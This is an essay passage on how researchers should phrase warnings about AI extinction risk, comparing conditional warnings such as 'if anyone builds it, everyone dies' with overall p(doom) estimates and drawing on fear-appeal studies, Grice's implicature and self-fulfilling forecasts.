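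Frightening people is fairly easy. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments on threatening road-safety messages, with 3,044 participants. Among the 619 whose fear was measured, there was a large correlation (0.64) between seeing a threatening message and feeling afraid.

*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, finds that frightening messages generally improved people's attitudes to vaccination and their intentions to get vaccinated. But only one study measured behaviour, and there a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours using fear, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers it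 ineffective.

Much of the argument is about *efficacy*, a person's belief that something would work against the danger and that she can do it. According to the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, a frightened person who believes she can act will try to deal with the danger, but one who feels helpless will try to deal with her fear instead, perhaps by denying the threat. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined many studies in 2015 and found that fear messages generally work, and work better when they also tell people what they can do.

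A flat prediction of extinction presents an enormous threat and gives people nothing to do about it. Soares's conditional implies that extinction can be avoided by not building the machine, but only a few people can make that choice. To give the nurse a sense of efficacy, he would have to add something she could do, such as support a treaty or question an election candidate. The bill from Sanders and Casar gives American listeners a specific request to make, although they may feel just as helpless once they learn that it is unlikely to pass.

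The health research can't show how well such additions would work for AI. A vaccine protects the person who gets it even if others don't, but signing a petition achieves nothing unless many other people sign and a government responds. A listener would therefore need confidence in other people as well as in herself. That may be why a conditional warning works better on legislators or AI engineers, who have more influence over whether advanced AI gets built.

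### What extinction headlines did in experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested news headlines on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. In each of three experiments, participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and their opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

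The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment found no drop. This is fairly good evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such talk could still affect funding and regulators' attention, which the experiments didn't measure.

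The experiments are less informative about conditional warnings, because Hoes and Gilardi didn't vary whether a headline had a condition. Their question about capability also combined two ideas, because they asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Participants who gave higher ratings after reading the headlines may have become more afraid of advanced AI, more convinced that it was coming, or both.

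The other two questions were clearer. One asked how likely each outcome was within ten years, and the other how significant its impact would be "if it were to occur". Participants considered catastrophic risks less likely than immediate harms but rated their impact about the same. That is odd if they were supposing that a catastrophe had happened, since it would be far worse than biased software. Perhaps they gave catastrophes lower impact ratings because they thought them unlikely, much as some people judge "if A, then B" by how likely A and B are to happen together. They may also have rated immediate harms so highly that the scale left little room for anything worse.

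Comparing readers' reactions to whole articles can't isolate the effect of making a warning conditional. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly gave AI experts one of four texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by Bill Joy mostly about the dangers of other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. This is a reasonable way to find out which text experts find persuasive. But if Russell's readers became more worried than Joy's, the cause could be Russell's reputation, his subject, his arguments or any "if" in the text.

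### An experiment to compare the two forms

Researchers could test how the condition affects people's understanding by giving them the same short news story with one sentence changed. In the conditional version, a scientist would say, "If anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, everyone on Earth will die." In the unconditional version, she would say, "Somebody will build superintelligence with current methods, and everyone on Earth will die." "AI will kill us all" would be a worse unconditional version because it leaves out the method as well as the "if".

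Some participants could read a version that makes both claims separately: "If anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, everyone on Earth will die, and I think somebody probably will." Researchers could also tell half the readers of each version about an action they can take, such as supporting a treaty. This would show whether being told about an action affects readers more than the conditional wording does.

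The experiment would need three main measures:

- **Recall of the condition.** A few days later, participants would write down what the scientist had claimed, and raters who didn't know which version each person had read would look for the "if". This question should come before any that mention a condition. Joslyn and Savelli warn that most studies can't detect their error because the researchers tell participants beforehand that a forecast is uncertain. Asking some participants immediately after they read the story would show whether the others had missed the condition or forgotten it.
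- **Perceived inevitability.** Participants would estimate the overall chance of extinction, the chance that somebody builds the machine, and the chance of extinction if somebody does and if nobody does. If readers of the conditional version gave a lower chance of extinction without the machine than readers of the flat version, that would be a sign of conditional perfection. The seven chips could come at the end, to identify people who answer with the conjunction.
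- **Willingness to act.** Participants could sign a real petition, write to a politician or donate part of their payment. These are better measures than stated intentions, which may not lead to action, as the vaccination research suggests.

Researchers should also look for harmful reactions. *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news*, a study of 598 people in China, examined whether fear was associated with discrimination as well as with taking precautions. Researchers studying AI warnings could ask people whether they approve of attacks on data centres or threats against engineers. That would test the claim by *Reason*'s reviewer that talk of inevitable death might encourage terrorism.

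If 50% of one group and 55% of another remembered the condition, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third experiment, enough for three such groups.

If readers of the conditional version considered extinction less inevitable and signed the petition more often than readers of the flat version, Soares would have a practical reason to keep his "if", and reporters who drop it would be doing more harm than they realise. If most readers of the conditional version remembered a flat prediction, it would matter less whether reporters kept the condition, and speakers would need to repeat or explain it. The flat version might also produce more signatures, because some people act only when they think a danger is coming.

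## Which form is honest

A warning can be accurate word for word and still mislead people. A researcher might think that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, and that somebody will probably build it. She could tell the public only the conditional claim, only her overall estimate, or both.

### The case for stopping at "if"

An AI engineer knows more than most people about how neural networks learn, but probably no more about whether the US Senate would ratify a treaty. If she makes only the conditional claim, she keeps to the subject she knows. Some of her listeners will also help decide whether anyone builds advanced AI, and it would be odd to give them a probability for their own decision.

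Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) partly because it leaves out what people decide. In the thread at the centre of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complains that after he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for AGI at parties, they started trading p(doom) instead. He writes that they should want "action-conditional doom", the chance of catastrophe given some course of action. He adds that people with the same number may picture the problem in very different ways, as Marta and Tom did. He also thinks the number has become a "weird astrological sign" that people use to tell one another who they are.

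A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* similarly complains that nobody ties p(doom) to a particular response. The commenter argues that this makes it look like a constant of nature, so people start to feel that nothing they do matters.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, went further in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast Doom Debates. He told the host, Liron Shapira, that humans are in control of their fate, "at least as a species", and that probability is the wrong tool for describing a situation where people have power. When Shapira pressed him, he put the chance of doom between 80% and 95%, but insisted on the words "conditional on charging forth". He also said he wasn't a doomer, which is consistent with that estimate because he thinks people can still choose not to charge forth.

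### Can people put odds on their own choices?

Harms's objection resembles "deliberation crowds out prediction", a thesis that philosophers have debated since the 1970s. The debate is over whether a person can treat an action as a live option and also assign a probability to doing it (Askell 2019, *Does deliberation limit prediction?*). Liu and Price trace the thesis to Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, who thought such probabilities problematic or even incoherent.

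One argument for it starts from the fact that philosophers often measure how strongly a person believes something by the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose Anna is choosing between tea and coffee and slightly prefers tea. A friend offers her a £10 bet that pays £100 if she orders coffee. Anna takes the bet and orders coffee. She would have done the same at much worse odds, as long as the profit was worth more to her than the tea. Her willingness to bet shows how much she wants tea and money, but not how likely she was to order coffee.

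Spohn and Levi also argued that the probability would be useless to Anna. If she somehow knew that she was 70% likely to order tea, she would still have to decide what to drink, and the 70% wouldn't be a reason to order tea or not to.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi prefers the weaker thesis that someone who is choosing has to regard every option as a serious possibility. Even this would rule out one common way of talking about AI, because a chief executive couldn't honestly consider whether to stop building superintelligence while being certain that her company will continue.

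James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek all reject the claim that deliberation leaves no room for such probabilities. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek examines the arguments about agency, betting and decision theory and finds none convincing. Vavova, in a reply, summarises him as holding that the claim has absurd consequences and conflicts with mainstream epistemology.

The betting argument seems to prove too little. Anna's bet changed what she was going to order, so it was a bad way to measure her expectation, but she might still have had one. A man who has ordered fish at the same restaurant fifty times can be fairly sure when he opens the menu that he will order it again, even though he is free to order the steak.

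Predictions about oneself can also be useful. A smoker who has quit and started again four times has good evidence that he will give in again, and he would be foolish to ignore it when deciding whether to keep cigarettes in the house. Levi could accept this example, though, because the smoker is predicting a later choice rather than the one he is making now.

Part of the dispute is about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the thesis holds if a person's degree of belief is simply her willingness to bet, but that a trivial change to this definition makes the thesis fail. On this account, Joyce rejects the thesis because of how he chooses to use words such as "intention" and "belief".

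Predicting and deciding are different activities. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a hypothetical volunteer who lets neuroscientists put a chip in her brain that controls her thoughts. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She now predicts that she will walk, but only because she has evidence that she will, and she hasn't decided to go. An ordinary decision also gives a person a belief about what she will do, but that belief comes from her reasons for acting.

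Company executives easily blur forecasts and decisions. When Amodei calls a pause infeasible, he is predicting what rivals and governments would do, but he is also giving a reason for his own company's decision. A listener who hears only a forecast will miss that the company has made a choice.

Spohn's thesis gives limited support to people who would make only the conditional claim, because it concerns a person's own choices. A researcher in Berkeley isn't choosing for Congress or the Chinese government, so even if Spohn was entirely right, the researcher could put a probability on what they will do, just as she could on rain tomorrow.

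### One person and many

Most people could also object that their own choices hardly affect the risk. Suppose a woman puts the overall risk at 50% and thinks a lifetime of campaigning would lower it to 49.999%. She can call the risk 50% whatever she decides to do, because both figures round to 50%.

Harms would presumably answer that he was talking about the species. Voters together decide an election, even though a single vote almost never does. Similarly, if ten million people each wrote a letter that lowered the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, together they would lower it by a full point. Each could truthfully say that her own letter made almost no difference, but if they all declined to write for that reason, the risk would stay a full point higher. People in similar positions also tend to reason alike, so one person's decision to write gives her some evidence about what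 others will do. Philosophers disagree about whether that gives her any further reason to write.

The answer shows that humanity could stop, but that doesn't mean nobody can estimate whether it will. Humanity doesn't deliberate as Anna does. Pollsters forecast elections even though voters are free and read the polls before deciding how to vote. Some voters probably stay at home because the polls make the result look certain, which is a good reason to be careful about how to publish a forecast, but not to think it meaningless.

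Harms's argument is much stronger for a small group with real power. If a president and five chief executives ask a researcher for her overall estimate, her answer will mostly be a forecast of their own behaviour. They would do better to ask what happens if they go ahead and if they don't.

### What "if" suggests

A conditional can mislead people who aren't making the decision. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how in lectures at Harvard in 1967. He argued that people in conversation normally expect one another to be cooperative, which includes being truthful, relevant and as informative as the occasion requires. Listeners rely on this expectation to infer things the speaker hasn't said, which Grice called *implicatures*.

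In Paul Grice's best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student who wants a job teaching philosophy. The professor mentions only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. Both statements are true. But the professor knows that the reader wants to hear about the student's philosophy, and would have praised it if he could, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at it.

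The word "if" often suggests that the speaker doesn't know whether the condition will be met. Someone who says "If the trains are running tomorrow, I'll visit" seems not to know whether they are. If she knew they were, she would just say "I'll visit tomorrow." Likewise, a researcher who says "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" suggests that she has real doubts about whether anyone will build it.

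Suppose a researcher warns that advanced AI will kill everyone if it is built. She puts the chance that somebody builds it at 95% and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 90%, so her overall estimate is about 86%. A listener who trusts her about the danger, but takes her "if" to mean that building it is about as likely as not, will arrive at 45%. She hasn't lied, but she could have predicted that he would come away with about half her own estimate.

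Grice also observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding to what she said. The professor could have written that the student was also a superb philosopher, and the researcher could add "and I think somebody will". Because the correction is so easy, a speaker who leaves it out is responsible for the misunderstanding.

But "if" doesn't always suggest doubt. When an electrician tells a customer, "If you touch that wire, it will kill you," the customer learns nothing about how likely he thinks she is to touch it. She controls whether that happens, so she doesn't need his forecast. A researcher who says "if" to the president and the chief executives is in the electrician's position, because they can control the condition. When the researcher says it to a couple wondering whether to have a child, she is closer to Grice's professor, because the couple can't do much about the condition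 and want to know what she expects.

A newspaper reaches both the senator and the couple. Soares's title is therefore fair to readers who might stop the builders, but less fair to everyone else unless he also tells them what he expects to happen, as he did in 2026.

### What the overall estimate is good for

People who are planning their lives need the overall figure. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, the hosts ask how someone who, like Shapira, sees a 50% chance that civilisation ends by 2040 can live well. A school leaver with that estimate might hesitate to start a medical career that takes fifteen years to pay off. Harms's 80 to 95% wouldn't help her by itself, because it assumes that people charge forth, and she would have to guess how likely that is.

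Shapira told Harms that his 50% combined futures in which people pause and futures in which they don't. His figure is much lower than Harms's, but they might agree completely about AI. If Shapira accepted Harms's range of 80% to 95% for futures without a pause and ignored the danger in futures with one, his 50% would imply a 53% (0.50 / 0.95) to 63% (0.50 / 0.80) chance that people don't pause. Harms advised him not to collapse everything into a single number, but somebody has to do that for the school leaver.

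An overall estimate can also start a conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* suggests asking employees of AI companies for theirs. An answer below 1% probably means the employee hasn't heard the arguments, so the next step is to explain them. An employee who answers 80% already accepts them, so it makes more sense to discuss what she should do. One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, particularly for someone with views as strong as Yudkowsky's.

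The same defence of p(doom) gives its author's own figure, about 80%, and explains the other 20%. Most of that 20% is the chance that the US government makes sure nobody on Earth builds superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, and a little is the chance that the author is completely wrong. If a successful ban accounts for 17 of the 20 percentage points, the author expects everyone to die in 80 of the remaining 83 cases, a conditional risk of about 96%. The author therefore thinks that engineers will almost certainly fail to make the machine safe, but that governments might save everyone by stopping it from being built. A reader who saw only the 80% could easily think the author gave engineers a one-in-five chance of success.

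Listeners can also overestimate the expertise behind an overall estimate. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) points out that most journalists and members of the public who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, will assume it is an expert's estimate. He has some claim to expertise about how a model might go wrong, but the overall figure also depends on politics, so an audience that defers to him on it is deferring to his political judgment too.

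Refusing to estimate the political part is a poor solution, for the reason Schneider gave about climate scenarios. The speaker can state her guess and say that it is only a guess.

### Saying both

An engineer who has inspected a bridge can tell the town that the bridge will collapse under a forty-tonne lorry, but she knows no more than the police about whether a driver will ignore the weight limit. If she thinks one will, she should say so, because the town may then decide to put up a barrier instead of a sign. But she should make clear that her prediction about drivers is a guess, while her claim about the collapse is based on the inspection.

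A researcher can do the same: "Superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, and I say that as someone who trains these systems. I also expect somebody to build it, but I'm guessing about that like everyone else." Employees of the leading companies would have to change the last part, because they know something about their managers' plans.

This takes longer, and warnings get only a few seconds of attention. Harms and Shapira spent just over three minutes on the exchange in which they discovered that one had given a conditional figure and the other an overall one, and their podcast's listeners had chosen to hear more than two hours about AI. A television interviewer would have cut them off. An editor with room for one number will probably print the larger, and a listener who hears two may average them or suspect that the speaker is hedging.

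Yet the shortest addition, "and I think somebody will", is only five words. It doesn't give a number or explain where the belief comes from, but it removes the false suggestion of doubt. A speaker with room for only one claim can honestly choose the one her audience needs, as long as she readily gives the other when asked.

### Whether either number deserves stating

Gold would rather AI researchers gave no probabilities of extinction. He writes that epidemiologists in the Covid pandemic could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. The figures therefore rest on personal judgment rather than data. He objects only to putting a "made-up probability" in warnings, not to the warnings themselves.

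Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with a probability calculated three and a half centuries ago, which anyone could check by repeating the calculation with the same sources. No one can do this for the p(doom) figures it lists: roughly 95 to 100% for Yudkowsky, 10 to 20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen.

Even reporting these figures is difficult. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives Hinton's estimate as more than 50%. That figure and the other figure reported for him might both be right. Harms told Shapira that he has one estimate based on his own reasoning and another that allows for other people's views, and Hinton may have given one of each at different times. An average of experts' estimates should use the first kind, because estimates that already allow for other experts' views would count those views twice.

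Some people who are very worried about AI share Gold's dislike of numbers. Yudkowsky writes that turning vague intuitions into probabilities may distort them, and that most people were never trained to do it well. The post about his thread quotes Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who refused to give an interviewer his p(doom). Nanda said he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

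Vague words are not obviously better than numbers. Gold himself writes that AI poses "serious risks", and a reader can't tell whether he would put the risk of extinction at 5% or at one in a million. Numbers also let other people catch mistakes. If someone gives a 50% chance that anybody builds the machine, a 60% chance that it would kill everyone if built, and an overall risk of 50%, a listener can object that the machine accounts for only 30 points and ask where the other 20 come from. As a compromise, the post about Yudkowsky's thread recommends giving a range such as "between 10 and 40%" instead of a single figure or a word like "probably".

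Whether a range is precise enough depends on the decision. A doctoral researcher who commented on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter starts by working out the *decision threshold*, the probability at which someone would choose differently. If a government would pay for a treaty at any risk above 1%, it doesn't need to know whether the risk is 10% or 40%, and experts who disagree about that can still give it the same advice. To justify not paying, someone would have to argue that the risk is below 1%, which is also a claim about a probability and has no more data behind it than Hubinger's.

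Gold's objection applies more strongly to the conditional part of an overall estimate than to the chance that the condition is met. Forecasters have a long record of predicting elections, treaties and corporate investment, and they can check some of their expectations about AI companies every few months, but nobody has any record of predicting what a superintelligence would do. So the conditional estimate, which an engineer is supposed to be better qualified to give, has less direct evidence behind it. She can explain better than a taxi driver why training might produce the wrong aims, but her percentage may not be much better than his. She could reasonably give her reasons first, then a wide range of probabilities.

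### Warnings that aim to be wrong

A public prediction can change what it predicts. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer as wealth became more concentrated. Socialists who took up Marx's ideas helped workers to organise, which slowed the process he had described. In 1948 Merton described the opposite case, in which a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. He called such a prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy.

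People who say that AI will kill everyone usually hope their prediction will prompt others to prevent it, as Marx's did. But if they persuade companies that rivals are bound to go ahead, they risk helping the prediction come true, as predicting a bank's failure can cause a run on it.

Suppose an honest forecaster is estimating the risk of extinction. The risk would be 60% if nobody said anything, but it falls by 0.4 percentage points for every percentage point she forecasts, because alarmed people press their governments to act. If she announces 60%, the risk falls to 36% and her forecast is wrong. If she announces 20%, people are less alarmed and the risk falls only to 52%. Her forecast comes true only if she announces about 43%, which alarms people just enough to bring the risk down to that figure. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon,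 showed that a forecaster can always find such a figure as long as the public's response has no sudden jumps.

Politics does have sudden jumps. Suppose governments will ban superintelligence if the forecaster announces a risk of 50% or more, and otherwise do nothing. The risk is 5% with a ban and 60% without one. Announcing any figure of 50% or more would make the true risk 5%, and announcing any lower figure would leave it at 60%, so every overall figure she could publish would be wrong. She could still truthfully say that the risk is 60% if governments do nothing and 5% if they ban superintelligence. This is perhaps the best argument for the conditional, although it applies only to people whose forecasts governments act on, since anyone else can publish an overall figure without changing the risk.

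The philosopher Hans Jonas thought warnings should be judged by what they prevent. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that when a technology could destroy humanity, people should pay more attention to predictions of disaster than to predictions of success. Someone who predicts a disaster is trying to prevent it, he wrote, so it would be unjust to mock her afterwards because it didn't happen.

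Jonas's rule is about which predictions to act on. It doesn't justify making a prediction you don't believe. A government can prepare for a flood that it considers only 5% likely, and say so. The injustice that worried Jonas would also be rarer if people who warned of disasters stated their conditions, because a flood that the engineers prevented would then be harder to mistake for a false alarm.

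The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy goes further in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), whose title means roughly "For an enlightened doomsaying". He thinks people often know that a catastrophe is possible without really believing it, because a merely possible catastrophe seems unreal. He therefore proposes that they think of the catastrophe as their fixed future, but with a small gap through which they might escape, and that they act to escape it.

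This may well be a good way to take a danger seriously, and Dupuy explains openly what he is doing. But someone who hears only "The catastrophe is our destiny" on television can't tell that the speaker is following a philosophical method. Yudkowsky's 2022 announcement that survival was unattainable caused similar confusion.

Suppose instead that a speaker exaggerates on purpose. She believes the overall risk is 50%, but tells the public that everyone is certain to die, hoping to frighten them into supporting a ban. If she expects this to work, she doesn't even expect her statement to be true. She might defend the lie by arguing that, with about eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by five percentage points would save 400 million lives on average, and that most people would lie to save far fewer.

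Her defence assumes that the lie works, but frightened people who feel helpless may deny the threat instead of fighting it. If a journalist found out what she really believed, the public would have less reason to trust other researchers, including careful ones. The lie would also give officials worse information for comparing a ban with other measures. And if she puts the risk at 90% once somebody builds the machine, she has little need to exaggerate, since telling people that would frighten them enough.

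### One statement in four versions

In a September 2026 post, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Restating this as a conditional claim requires figures he didn't give, so suppose he sees a 40% chance that somebody builds superintelligence with current methods by 2036, and a 30% chance that it then kills everyone. If we ignore every other danger from AI, his overall estimate would be 12%.

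| Version | What a listener learns | What she would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall:** "I put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at 12%." | How worried he is in total, and by when | How much of the 12% is about machines and how much about politics, and whether anyone can do anything |
| **Conditional:** "If anyone builds superintelligence with current methods by 2036, there's a 30% chance that it kills everyone." | How dangerous he thinks the machine is, and what people could avoid doing | Whether he expects anyone to build it |
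| **Both:** "If anyone builds superintelligence with current methods by 2036, there's a 30% chance that it kills everyone. That comes from my work on alignment. I'd guess there's a 40% chance that somebody will, which makes 12% overall." | Both beliefs, and which one rests on his own field | Why he believes the 30%, and which laws he expects |
| **No numbers:** "AI could kill everyone, and my company has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence." | A reason to worry | Whether he thinks the danger is remote or likely |

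Two imaginary colleagues show how much the choice of form matters. One, who resembles Marta, puts the danger of the machine at 90% but the chance that anyone builds it by 2036 at only 13%. Her overall estimate is about 12%, the same as his, so she could publish his overall claim unchanged. The other agrees with him that the machine carries a 30% risk but is certain that somebody will build it. She could publish his conditional claim unchanged, although her overall estimate is 30%, two and a half times his.

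A reporter could still distinguish all three in one line. For Hubinger's supposed figures, that line would be "Anthropic scientist sees 12% extinction risk by 2036, or 30% if anyone builds superintelligence."
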